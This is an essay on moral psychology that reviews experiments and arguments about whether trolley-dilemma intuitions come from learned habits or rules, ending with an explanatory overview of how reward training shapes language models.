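Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), tested the prediction that people dislike harmless imitations of harm by measuring how much participants' blood vessels tightened, which is a sign of stress. They divided 108 people into three groups. One group performed five pretend harms, such as hitting an assistant's shin, which was really a plastic pipe under a trouser leg, or smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar movements without a pretend victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenter emphasized beforehand that each act was only pretend.

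The numbers below are average rises in resistance to blood flow, compared with when participants were resting.

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

Imagining the victim's pain can't easily explain the difference, because the watchers could imagine it just as well. Physical effort can't explain it either, since the third group made similar movements. The difference also appeared before anyone had acted. While participants were thinking about the first act, the average rise was about 90 in the group that was going to perform it and about 30 in the other two.

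The link to moral judgement was weaker. Participants later answered five dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and those whose vessels had tightened more were less willing to accept the harm (a correlation of −0.32 among the 71 people with usable data). But performing the pretend harms did not change a group's average answers. In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues found a similar correlation (−0.31) when they measured stress while people counted backwards in sevens. Perhaps people who are easily stressed are reluctant to endorse harm, whatever causes the stress.

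In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) looked at judgement more directly. They asked people how much it would upset them to perform harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and to see suffering they had not caused, such as someone stepping on broken glass. They then compared these ratings with how wrong the same people thought it was to harm one person to save several.

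| | People | Correlation with dislike of acts | Correlation with dislike of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: everything in one session | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Experiment 2: dilemmas answered 2–3 years earlier | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Experiment 3: a separate group for each scale | 73 in each | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Dislike of acts predicted judgement better than dislike of suffering did in the second and third experiments, although in the third the difference was only just statistically significant. Miller and colleagues suggest that dislike of suffering might incline people both towards and against acting in these dilemmas, because several people suffer if nobody acts.

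Their fifth experiment avoided this problem by having only one victim, a dying man who asks someone to kill him. One group judged how wrong each of 23 methods would be, another estimated how much suffering each would cause, and a third said how upsetting each would be to act out in a film. Wrongness correlated at 0.66 with how upsetting the method was to act out and at 0.68 with suffering, and the two ratings together accounted for 79 percent of the variation in wrongness. So the finding that acts matter more than outcomes holds for some dilemmas, but not for moral judgement in general. Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, argue that concern about bad outcomes also contributes to people's verdicts on the dilemmas.

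Ayars points out that these are only correlations. People who care strongly about a rule against harming others might condemn real stabbings and also hate acting one out, without the dislike causing the condemnation. The fifth experiment compares methods instead of people but has a similar problem, because a method that seems especially brutal may be both more upsetting and more wrong.

Another prediction is that usual ways of harming people will seem morally worse than unusual ones. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Dillon and Cushman, still unpublished in 2014, in which participants prepared to pretend to harm someone. Some of the ways were usual, such as hitting a foot with a hammer, and others were unusual, such as using a rope and pulley to drop the hammer on the foot. Participants' blood pressure rose more for the usual ways. This supports the idea that people dislike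 familiar kinds of violence more, but the experiment did not measure moral judgement. Greene's comparison of the pole with bare hands comes closer to testing the prediction, and counts slightly against it.

### Planners and their moral answers

In the two-step task, researchers can estimate how much each participant plans by fitting a weighted average of the two kinds of value:

Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_stored(a)

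Here w is the planning weight. It is 1 for someone who only plans and 0 for someone who relies entirely on stored values.

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) used a version of the task in which wrong choices led to electric shocks for the participant on some trials and for a stranger on others. The researchers delivered a tenth of the shocks at the end. Among the 36 people they analysed, the average planning weight was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger.

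This difference is small. In the earlier example of a coin won after a rare transition, left was ahead by 0.2 on stored values, while right was ahead by 0.08 on planning. Combining the two puts left ahead by 0.046 with a planning weight of 0.55 and by 0.074 with a weight of 0.45, so the participant would lean towards repeating the choice in both cases.

Lockwood and colleagues think it unlikely that people simply try less hard for strangers, because participants took equally long to choose for themselves and for the stranger. The difference also came from what participants did after a shock. They were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger, even if a rare transition had led to the shock, but a choice that had spared the stranger had no such effect.

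The links between model-free learning and moral judgement were mixed. Participants who most strongly rejected harming one person to help others also showed more model-free learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would expect. But when participants judged 23 harmful acts, model-free learning correlated with sensitivity to how much suffering an act caused, not to how unpleasant it was to perform. The habit account predicts the opposite. The researchers suggest that model-free learning may respond directly to recent outcomes. That may be right, but it makes the first correlation weaker support for the habit account. Both correlations come from exploratory tests on fewer than 40 people, so neither is strong evidence.

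A much larger project asked whether people who reason more are more utilitarian. In ordinary trolley cases, someone who cares a great deal about consequences can look the same as someone who doesn't mind harming people. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, therefore used pairs of dilemmas in some of their eight studies. For example, one version asks whether it is acceptable to experiment on animals to find a life-saving drug, and the other asks whether it is acceptable to do so for a skin product. Suppose someone rejects harm in a share C of the cases where it does little good, and in a share I of the cases where it does a lot of good. The usual formulas are

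U = C − I  and  D = I / (1 − U)

where U is the strength of the person's utilitarian tendency and D is the strength of their deontological tendency. Someone who rejects harm in 90 percent of the low-benefit cases and 50 percent of the high-benefit cases has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83. For someone who rejects it in 60 percent and 50 percent, U is 0.1 and D is 0.56. An ordinary trolley study would treat these two people as alike, because both reject half of the high-benefit cases.

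Across the five studies that used this method, people who scored higher on measures of reasoning had a higher U on average, but their D was no different. Four of these studies (1,096 participants) measured reasoning with a two-step task, in which some participants collected treasure in space and others chose doors that led to shocks for an imaginary person. Patil and colleagues say that these four studies "modestly supported" the prediction that planners are more utilitarian, and that the strength of the link depended on the version of the task.

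This is some evidence for the planning half of the accounts, but little for the habit half. The pooled results showed no sign that people who plan less have a higher D, which one might expect if refusals come from relying on stored values. However, the planning weight measures how much someone relies on stored values in general, not which values they have stored, so someone who acts almost entirely from habit but has never got into trouble for pushing anyone should be quite willing to push.

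The two-step task also may not measure what it is supposed to. A participant who wrongly thinks that the first picture itself affects the chance of a shock would avoid that picture after every shock, regardless of the transition. The researcher would record model-free learning, although the participant was planning with a wrong model. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found that their model fitted choices for self and stranger equally well, so such a mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the two. It could still explain some of the model-free learning they found in both.

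### Learning which way of deciding to trust

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people different histories of outcomes and looked at how their moral choices changed. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, or whether to leave a job at a laboratory that tests on animals. In every dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option, and cost-benefit reasoning, which compares the expected good and bad effects, favoured the other. The rule required action in some dilemmas and inaction in others, so a general preference for inaction would not look like a preference for rules.

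After each choice, participants read what had happened as a result. The researchers randomly chose who would always get good outcomes from cost-benefit options and bad ones from rule options, and who would get the reverse. In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share choosing the cost-benefit option changed as follows:

| | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit options turned out well | 51.8% | 68.2% |
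| Rule options turned out well | 55.7% | 44.3% |

A short history of outcomes can change people's moral choices, though it did not change everyone's. After 12 dilemmas in which following the rule had never worked, almost a third of people still followed it in the last one. People's choices changed more than their judgements of how morally right an act was. In the second experiment, with 380 people, the effect on these judgements was not statistically significant, although it appeared when the researchers combined all the experiments.

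Participants can't simply have learned the value of a particular act, because the acts differed from one dilemma to the next. Maier and colleagues propose that many participants showed strategy-level learning, meaning that they learned from outcomes which way of deciding to trust. A model-free strategy learner would store one value for following rules and another for cost-benefit reasoning. A model-based one would estimate how likely each way of deciding is to produce a good outcome. The researchers compared both with learners who learn only whether acting is better than not acting. The table shows what share of people each type of learning described best in the second, third and fourth experiments.

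| | Cost-benefit options turned out well | Rule options turned out well |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, about strategies | 74–87% | 19–40% |
| Model-based, about acting or not acting | 4–9% | 50–62% |
| Model-free, of either kind | 6–11% | 4–13% |
| No learning | 3–7% | 4–6% |

Strategy-level learning was much more common when cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applies to every dilemma, whereas there are many rules. Someone who learns that telling the truth leads to good outcomes has not learned much about whether to buy stolen records.

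Very few people seemed to be model-free learners. The second experiment also included a measure based on Cushman's pretend harms, in which participants imagined acts such as shooting a prop gun. If cost-benefit successes had made harmful acts seem less bad in themselves, the group that experienced those successes should have minded these acts less. The two groups differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

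The experiments were not a good test of the idea that people store values for acts, because no particular act came up often enough for its stored value to change much. The evidence against the idea is therefore weaker than it first appears. Even if Cushman is right about where people's dislike of shooting others comes from, a few stories about tax evaders and animal testing should not reduce it.

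The experiments were also poorly suited to distinguishing model-free from model-based learning about strategies. Suppose two learners each use cost-benefit reasoning three times and get a good outcome each time. A model-free learner who starts with a value of 0, counts a good outcome as 1 and has a learning rate of 0.3 will then give the strategy a value of 0.66. A model-based learner who starts out thinking that all success rates are equally likely will expect it to succeed with probability 0.8. Both will use it more, so their choices will look much the same. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments for this comparison. Their two models also used different information, since the model-free one learned from how good people thought their decision had been, while the model-based one learned only from whether the outcome was good or bad.

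The learning carried over to other moral questions. In each of the first three experiments, people who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed later agreed more with statements in favour of harming some people to help others, with differences of 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The evidence about real behaviour is less clear. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two charities, one of which promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave this charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73, a difference that was only just significant. In the third experiment, with 834 people, the difference in donations across all participants was not significant.

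The effect was clearer among people who showed strategy-level learning. In the fourth experiment, with 727 people, it appeared among these learners about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. That makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the experimenters. However, the researchers identified the learners from their choices during the game, so even with random assignment, the learners in the two groups might have differed in other ways.

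### A two-step task with a moral choice

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), designed a task to separate the two kinds of learning. Its first choice is a moral dilemma, whereas earlier moral versions of the two-step task usually began with a choice between pictures or doors, and only the outcome was morally relevant. The participant has to steer a runaway wagon, loaded with explosives and pathogens, left or right. On the left is a city's reservoir, where an explosion would make about 100 people ill and kill about two of them. On the right, a colleague is working on a closed track and will probably die if the wagon goes that way. Moral rules favour going left, because the participant has a duty not to kill and orders to obey track closures, while cost-benefit reasoning favours going right.

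The equipment was unreliable and sent the wagon the wrong way 30 percent of the time. Either track could then turn out well or badly, with probabilities that drifted during the task. Each of the 130 participants made this choice 125 times. The table shows how often they repeated their previous choice.

| | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon went the way they sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
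| Wagon went the other way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

As in the original task, model-free learning and planning make opposite predictions only after rare transitions, shown in the second row. If people do some of each, the two effects should add up in the first row and roughly cancel out in the second, and they did. Both effects were statistically significant but very small, with odds ratios of 1.08 for model-free learning and 1.09 for planning (1 means no effect). People mostly repeated their previous choice, whatever had happened.

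The average planning weight was 45 percent, and Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that most people, if not all, used both kinds of learning. I would be cautious about that conclusion.

The same pattern would appear if participants ignored the trials on which the equipment failed because they had not chosen that track. The weights are also hard to interpret when people respond so little to outcomes. The statistical model initially treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so someone whose choices reveal little will get an estimate near 0.5. The researchers recovered the weights well in simulations, but real participants' choices may have revealed less than those of simulated participants.

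The task also does not show that people were learning about strategies. The dilemma was always the same, so they might have learned only which key to press or where to send a wagon. The researchers accept this and plan versions in which the dilemma changes between trials.

### Ayars's objections after the newer experiments

Ayars made three objections to Cushman's account in 2016, and the newer experiments answer only part of one of them.

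Ayars objected that nobody had shown that people with different reward histories make different moral judgements, and gave reasons to doubt that they do. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, for example, but in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept harm in cases like the footbridge. Children as young as three condemn the push, and Ayars found little sign of differences between cultures. The cultural point now looks weaker, because Awad and colleagues later found large differences between countries in how many people accept the push. Maier and colleagues' experiments also show that a history of outcomes can change moral choices. But the outcomes changed how much people relied on rules or on cost-benefit reasoning, apparently by changing what they expected to happen. None of these experiments changed the stored value of pushing and then found a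 change in moral judgement.

The objection that disliking an act is different from thinking it wrong still stands. The people who smacked a doll against a table found it stressful, but presumably did not think they had done anything wrong. Similarly, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon noted that many parents find it upsetting to spank their child but still think it is permissible. The correlations in Miller and colleagues' experiments suggest that dislike contributes to judgement, but not that it is enough by itself.

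The newer experiments do not address the objection about intended and foreseen harm. Ayars suggests looking for a case in which people store a value for reaching an outcome when it is their goal, but not when it is an obvious side effect. For instance, an experimenter could have some participants try to reach a blue screen while others reach it just as often on the way to something else, and then see whether a loss there affects both groups' later choices equally.

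### Rules instead of stored values

The main rival explanation is that people follow rules. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that everyone is born with a kind of moral grammar, like the innate grammar that some linguists think children use to learn a language. One of its principles resembles the doctrine of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy. The doctrine says that someone may cause a harm they foresee if the act is otherwise permissible, they do not intend the harm, there is no other way to achieve the good result, and the harm is not out of proportion to the good. Throwing the switch meets all four conditions, but pushing the man does not, because the plan works only if he is hit.

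This account explains the distinction between means and side effects directly, while Cushman's needs further assumptions. But it requires an explanation of where such a complicated rule comes from. Children rarely hear anyone state the rule, so some researchers think it must be innate.

Nichols, Ayars and others have argued that children could learn some rules of this sort from examples. Suppose that a rule against causing harm forbids 10 kinds of behaviour, and a broader rule against causing or allowing harm forbids 20. A child sees adults condemn three things, all cases of causing harm. If the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each is twice as likely under the narrow rule, so the three together favour it by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1. The child would reasonably conclude that the rule forbids only causing harm, and would then show omission bias without any stored value for acting.

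Nichols and Mallon also found that people make similar distinctions when there is little to be upset about. In their stories, a child who has been told not to break any teacups breaks one while saving several others. People were more likely to say that the child had broken the rule if the child threw the cup to stop the danger than if the cup broke as a side effect. Most people probably have no painful experience of throwing teacups, so such experience is unlikely to explain the difference.

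Rules have trouble explaining other results, though. The doctrine of double effect doesn't distinguish between harms by whether they involve muscular force, so it can't explain why pushing someone seems worse than dropping them through a trapdoor. Nor can it explain why people's blood vessels tighten before they hit a plastic pipe. Ayars suggests a mixed account that includes both rules and learned aversions, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

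### Habits without values

Even if moral refusals are habits, they may not come from stored values. The researchers Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig have proposed that people form habits just by repeating actions, whether or not the actions bring any reward. In their model, the strength of a habit H changes each time a person acts in a given situation:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1 − H(s,a) ]

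for the action taken, while the strength of every other action falls towards zero. Unlike the rule for Q-learning, this one does not include reward. With α at 0.1, ten repetitions raise a new habit's strength from 0 to 0.65, even if all ten turned out badly. Reward matters only indirectly, because it influences which actions people choose to repeat.

On this view, someone might refuse to push the man because they have spent years not pushing people, rather than because they attach a negative value to pushing. If someone has often pushed others and been punished for it, stored values should make them especially reluctant to push, while repetition should make them less reluctant, at least until they have spent some time behaving differently. However, repetition does not easily explain why people find pretend violence stressful, since the thought of doing other things they have never done, such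 as playing an unfamiliar instrument, probably doesn't raise their blood pressure.

A more basic worry is whether experiments can produce habits in people at all. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people's behaviour more habitual by training them for longer, which works in rats. Perhaps a laboratory session is too short, or people in experiments pay too much attention to act from habit. Much of the direct evidence that practice makes behaviour insensitive to outcomes comes from animals, so one should be careful about extending it to moral judgements that people form over a lifetime.

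Reflection also doesn't always favour cost-benefit answers, though one might expect it to if refusals were simply habits that thinking can overcome. Patil and colleagues cite a study by Byrd and Conway in which people who did well on tricky arithmetic problems had only stronger utilitarian tendencies, while people who did well on logical problems had stronger utilitarian and deontological tendencies. Some people who refuse to push may therefore have thought carefully about the consequences and still decided that a rule against killing matters more.

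## When a habitual moral answer is an error

Even if Cushman is right that people refuse to push the man because pushing has a negative stored value, it doesn't follow that they ought to push him, because correct judgements have causes too. A child who avoids a stove after burning a hand on it is acting on a stored value, and is right to avoid it. The belief that five deaths are worse than one must also have a cause, so if a causal explanation were enough to discredit a judgement, both answers to the trolley problem would be discredited.

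An explanation of a judgement counts against it only when combined with a claim about what the judgement should depend on. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, discusses Greene's example of juries in death penalty cases. Research shows that race affects their decisions. Race ought not to affect them, so some of their decisions are bad. The first premise is scientific and the second is moral. Lott accepts the argument but points out that it doesn't challenge anyone's values, since it only tells people who already oppose racial bias where it occurs. Greene has the more ambitious hope of showing that psychology can give people a reason to change their moral views.

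### Greene's argument from unfamiliar cases

Greene, in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), compares automatic responses to a camera's automatic settings and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. Greene argues that an automatic response can work well only if trial and error has shaped it. This may be a person's own experience, as with hot stoves, or the experience of earlier generations. Genes may pass on a fear of snakes, for example, and culture may pass on a fear of guns to people whom no gun has ever harmed. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have too little experience of any of these kinds to deal with it automatically. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

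1. Deontological judgements come mainly from automatic responses, and utilitarian judgements come mainly from conscious reasoning.
2. On unfamiliar problems, people should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.
3. Trolley cases and many public controversies, such as climate change, are unfamiliar.
4. So on these problems, people should trust deontological judgements less than utilitarian ones.

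In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) objects that Greene never says how much experience makes a problem familiar. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but most learners have spent years riding in cars and hearing adults talk about traffic. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can presumably teach them something about driving. The footbridge case also has familiar parts, since everyone knows what pushing and killing are. But no two decisions are exactly alike, so every problem is a little unfamiliar.

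*The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) partly answers this objection with a later version of the argument, which distinguishes stored values from planning. To acquire good intuitions, a learner needs representative cases and feedback that matches the values it is supposed to serve. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Whether an intuition can be trusted therefore depends mainly on whether acts still have the results they had during learning. In the footbridge case they don't, because violence nearly always has bad results but here, by stipulation, has the best result available.

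Greene imagines three rats in a devaluation test, all full but with a strong urge to keep pressing the lever for food. One decides that pressing is a duty. Another thinks that any rat of good character would press. The third notices that the food benefits no one and stops, a little uneasily. The rats are caricatures of Kant, Aristotle and Mill, and Greene thinks that philosophers who reject utilitarianism because of the footbridge case are making the same mistake as the first two.

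Even in a stable world, feedback may reward the wrong thing. Greene thinks this explains many moral disagreements between groups, because people learn which opinions about abortion or climate change the people around them approve of. Planning doesn't remove the problem. A rat that can't detect a slow poison in its favourite food will eat the food whether it plans or acts from habit.

Greene also says that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two people who contradict each other, if there is a right answer, but not of a whole population. If most people reject the push and a few accept it, perhaps only the few are wrong.

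### Where the argument needs a moral premise

Greene writes that the principle about unfamiliar problems offers guidance while "presupposing nothing about what is morally good or bad". That may be true, but the principle alone doesn't show that refusing to push is a mistake. We can say that the full rat is making a mistake by the standard of its own wants, because it doesn't want the food. The footbridge case has no equally obvious standard.

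If pushing people is bad only because of its usual results, the stored value is an estimate of those results, and in this case the estimate is wrong. But if it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save others, the stored value gives the right answer, even though nobody acquired it by thinking about rights. Calling it a misfire assumes that only consequences matter, which deontologists deny.

A weaker conclusion doesn't need this assumption. People would feel averse to pushing whether or not it was wrong in this case, so their aversion is poor evidence that it is wrong. This seems right to me, and fairly important. But it doesn't support pushing, just as a broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees doesn't show that the temperature is something else.

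We could conclude that the bystander should push only if we added that saving more lives is good and that nothing else outweighs it here. Greene argues that the value of saving lives is better justified because it attaches to a goal rather than a type of act, so it still makes sense when acts have unusual results. However, this doesn't show that saving lives is the only goal worth having. In the planning formula, U(o) can include anything the planner cares about, which might include whether somebody was killed as a means.

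### Can learned intuitions be right?

Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, is more optimistic about intuition, because learning can produce much more than a table of stored values. When a rat reaches a fork in a familiar maze, activity in its mental map represents each path ahead in turn. While the rat rests, this activity sometimes traces short cuts the rat has never taken. Railton thinks that people similarly build models of what acts do to everyone affected, and that their intuitions can draw on these models. A person might then respond intuitively to something morally relevant that they can't put into words.

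People's condemnation of the adult siblings who have sex may be an example of such an error. Greene reports Railton's reply that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. On this view, people have noticed a real danger, and the lucky outcome doesn't show that the risk was wise.

Railton also describes a trolley-like case in which someone can save a busload of people by pushing an innocent person into a terrorist who is about to board with a bomb. Most people in Railton's informal surveys approve of the push, although it is deliberate and deadly. Greene replies that the push may still trigger an aversion, which the context makes easy to override. That could be true, but his account would be hard to refute if it could explain every case of approval this way.

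Railton and Greene disagree mainly about how often people's experience is good enough to give them reliable intuitions. Railton accepts that unrepresentative experience produces bad intuitions, and Greene accepts that intuitions work fairly well in everyday dealings with other people. One of Railton's examples is a defence lawyer who senses that the jury is unmoved, abandons a detached style, and wins by speaking from the heart. Greene imagines a prosecutor with an even better feel for the jury, who plays on its racial fears until it convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers have learned a lot about persuading people, but this experience needn't have taught either of them what justice requires.

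### The deontologist's reply

Deontologists can also reply that the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect matters, regardless of how people became sensitive to it. Greene suspects that the doctrine of double effect merely summarises people's intuitions about cases. If so, citing the doctrine to defend those intuitions would be circular.

Lott agrees that this would be a poor defence, but says philosophers have offered better ones. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats the victim as material for their own plans, which is a bad way for free and equal people to treat one another. Ralph Wedgwood argued that the reasons against an act depend partly on how closely the agent is involved in its bad effects, and that agents are more closely involved in effects they intend. Neither argument simply appeals to the footbridge case. Lott says that,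 whatever psychologists discover, the distinction is justified if one of these defences works and the doctrine is in difficulty if none does.

The first half of this seems convincing to me, but the second half needs more argument. Justifications have to stop somewhere. Most people couldn't give a further argument for the claim that suffering is bad, and they don't give up the claim for that reason. When an intuition is the only support for a belief, it matters whether people would have the intuition even if the belief were false, and psychology can help answer that. So Greene's evidence should worry a deontologist who relies only on how the footbridge case feels, more than one who accepts Quinn's argument.

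### When following a rule works better

Someone who cares only about consequences may still do better by following rules. In *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules*, Bennis, Medin and Bartels (2010) argue that it is far from clear that calculation gives the best results, except in the few cases where people can anticipate the consequences unambiguously. When they can't, a rule can serve as a heuristic, a simple policy that works well on the whole without a new prediction each time.

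Maier and colleagues illustrate this with the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner carrying 164 people towards a stadium that holds 70,000. Shooting appears to save far more lives than it takes. But the passengers might have been about to overpower the hijackers, and the pilot's decision could weaken a valuable norm against killing. So even if only consequences matter, the pilot may have been wrong to decide by calculation.

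Even a small error rate can be enough to make a rule against killing better than case-by-case judgment. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 emergencies, somebody wonders whether killing one person would save five others. In 20 of them it would, and in the other 1,980 the five would survive anyway. The people deciding are right 95 percent of the time in both types of case, and they kill whenever they think it will save the five.

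| | Number of killings | Effect on lives, compared with never killing |
|---|---|---|
| The killing is needed | 95% of 20 = 19 | 19 × (5 − 1) = 76 saved |
| The killing is not needed | 5% of 1,980 = 99 | 99 × 1 = 99 lost |
| Total | 118 | 23 lost |

A rule against killing would therefore save 23 more lives than calculation, even though calculation nearly always gives the right answer. If e is the error rate, the two policies do equally well when 20 × 4 × (1 − e) = 1,980e, so e is about 3.9 percent, and calculation is the better policy only when the error rate is lower than that.

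The result depends on how rarely the killing is needed. If it were needed in 200 of the 2,000 emergencies, calculators with the same 5 percent error rate would save 760 lives and lose 90, and the rule would be much worse. In the trolley problem there is no such error, because the push is guaranteed to work. A utilitarian can consistently say that refusing to push has the worse result in that story and that we are better off living among people who would refuse.

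*In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), a reply by Greene and Max Bazerman, argues that Bennis and colleagues' advice shows how to improve cost-benefit analysis and gives no reason to abandon it. The example above partly supports this view, since it uses cost-benefit analysis to choose a policy. Another commentary, *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), says, however, that the assumptions under which such analysis works best almost never hold. But rules can also do harm. *Moral rules* (2011), a blog post on the same debate, gives the example of people who oppose a vaccination even though refusing it would lead to more harm.

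Greene agrees that people should probably rely on good moral habits most of the time. Freiman argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that Greene's principles require more, because ordinary moral judgements may work for some everyday decisions only if people stop regarding them as tools for producing good consequences.

### Errors by the judge's own standards

Whether it is a mistake to refuse the push thus depends on which moral theory is true. But we can identify some errors without settling that, by comparing a person's verdicts with what the same person says should matter. A judgement involves an error if:

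1. the verdict changes with a feature that the judge agrees is irrelevant, such as the wording;
2. the verdict fails to change when a feature that the judge agrees is relevant changes enough to make a difference; or
3. the reason the judge gives does not fit the verdict.

These criteria assume that people should be consistent, without assuming which features are relevant. Railton lists consistency among the standards that rival moral theories share.

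Personal force is a good example for the first criterion. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), people who realise that force affected their intuitions often reject it as morally irrelevant, and one participant admitted being "fooled". Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, distinguish this problem from Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems. If an irrelevant feature strongly influences deontological judgements about trolley cases, those judgements are at least somewhat unreliable. Lott rejects the argument from unfamiliarity but accepts that it is significant when judgements depend on something the judges consider irrelevant. Discovering this dependence still doesn't settle which verdict they should change, because they could restore consistency by accepting both the push and the trapdoor or by rejecting both.

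Researchers can look for such errors without asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose 70 percent of a large group approve of an act under one wording, and 40 percent of a similar group approve under another. Then at least 30 percent of people would give different answers to the two wordings. Before calling this an error, researchers should check that people think both wordings describe the same act.

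It is less clear whether people regard the difference between doing harm and allowing it as irrelevant. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated both choices at once, the total harm affected their approval but the distinction between doing and allowing did not. Perhaps people don't endorse the distinction when they can compare the options directly, but they may have been paying more attention to the numbers.

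The second criterion resembles the devaluation test. If someone says that the number of lives saved can justify a push, but refuses equally firmly for five people and for five million, their verdict probably isn't responding to the number. The change in number has to be large enough, because someone who would push to save a thousand can consistently refuse to push for five or for fifty. Someone who believes that killing is wrong whatever the benefit doesn't fail the test, because the number is irrelevant on that view.

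People who condemn the siblings because of birth defects fail the third criterion, since the story rules out pregnancy. Their verdict may still be right, for Railton's reason or another. Similarly, someone might reject the push because they think it is always wrong to use a person as a means, but accept the loop case, in which the victim's body stops the train. That person has to give up either the reason or one of the verdicts. Many people in Hauser and colleagues' survey had no reason to offer, which is different from having one that doesn't fit.

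Researchers can apply the same three criteria to a language model by asking it in a separate prompt whether the feature matters. A person or model can meet all three and still be morally wrong. For example, a juror who openly believes that race should affect the verdict may be consistent.

The usual trolley asymmetries differ in how much moral theory it takes to call them errors:

| Difference in the verdicts | When it is an error |
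|---|---|
| Harm as a means seems worse than harm as a side effect | If only consequences matter, but not if double effect is correct |
| Harm by action seems worse than equal harm by inaction | If only consequences matter, but not if the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help |
| Pushing seems worse than using a trapdoor | If the judge agrees that personal force is irrelevant, whatever theory they hold |
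| One wording seems worse than another | If the judge agrees that both describe the same act, whatever theory they hold |

Not all deontologists accept double effect, so some would also count the first difference as an error. The push and the switch differ in both the first and third ways. A defender of double effect can therefore justify judging the push more harshly than the switch, but would need another argument for judging it more harshly than the trapdoor.

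## What reward training reinforces in a language model

The way developers train a language model affects which of these errors it is likely to make. They train it in stages, and each stage adjusts the same large set of numbers, called parameters. The model uses these parameters to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

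### From predicting text to earning reward

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it predicts the next token in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pretrained model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

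Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, with no reward signal. Developers use the same measure of error as in pretraining but apply it only to the response tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than to predict them. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, a later open model, used about a million.

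Reward training then makes responses more likely if they score highly, and the scores can come from several places. In the original method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people prefer. It gives each response a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

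so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. The reward model can then score millions of new responses without anyone reading them. Developers can also have a model grade responses against written rules, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe for OpenAI's GPT-5. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

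Developers now repeat and mix these stages. In some 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, they use reward to train specialist models in separate domains, then train one final model to match the specialists' outputs. The final model can therefore learn, by imitation, a tendency that reward produced in a specialist. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting far from where it started, which preserves much of what it learned from text.

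### An update without a model of consequences

Most reward training uses some version of the policy-gradient update:

Δθ ∝ A(x,y) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response the model has produced, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave it. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make that response more likely. The advantage, A, is the response's reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. The update makes the response more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower.

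*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) identifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the two main algorithms. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO trains an extra network to predict it, while GRPO averages the scores of several responses sampled for the same prompt. Both limit how much a single update can change the model.

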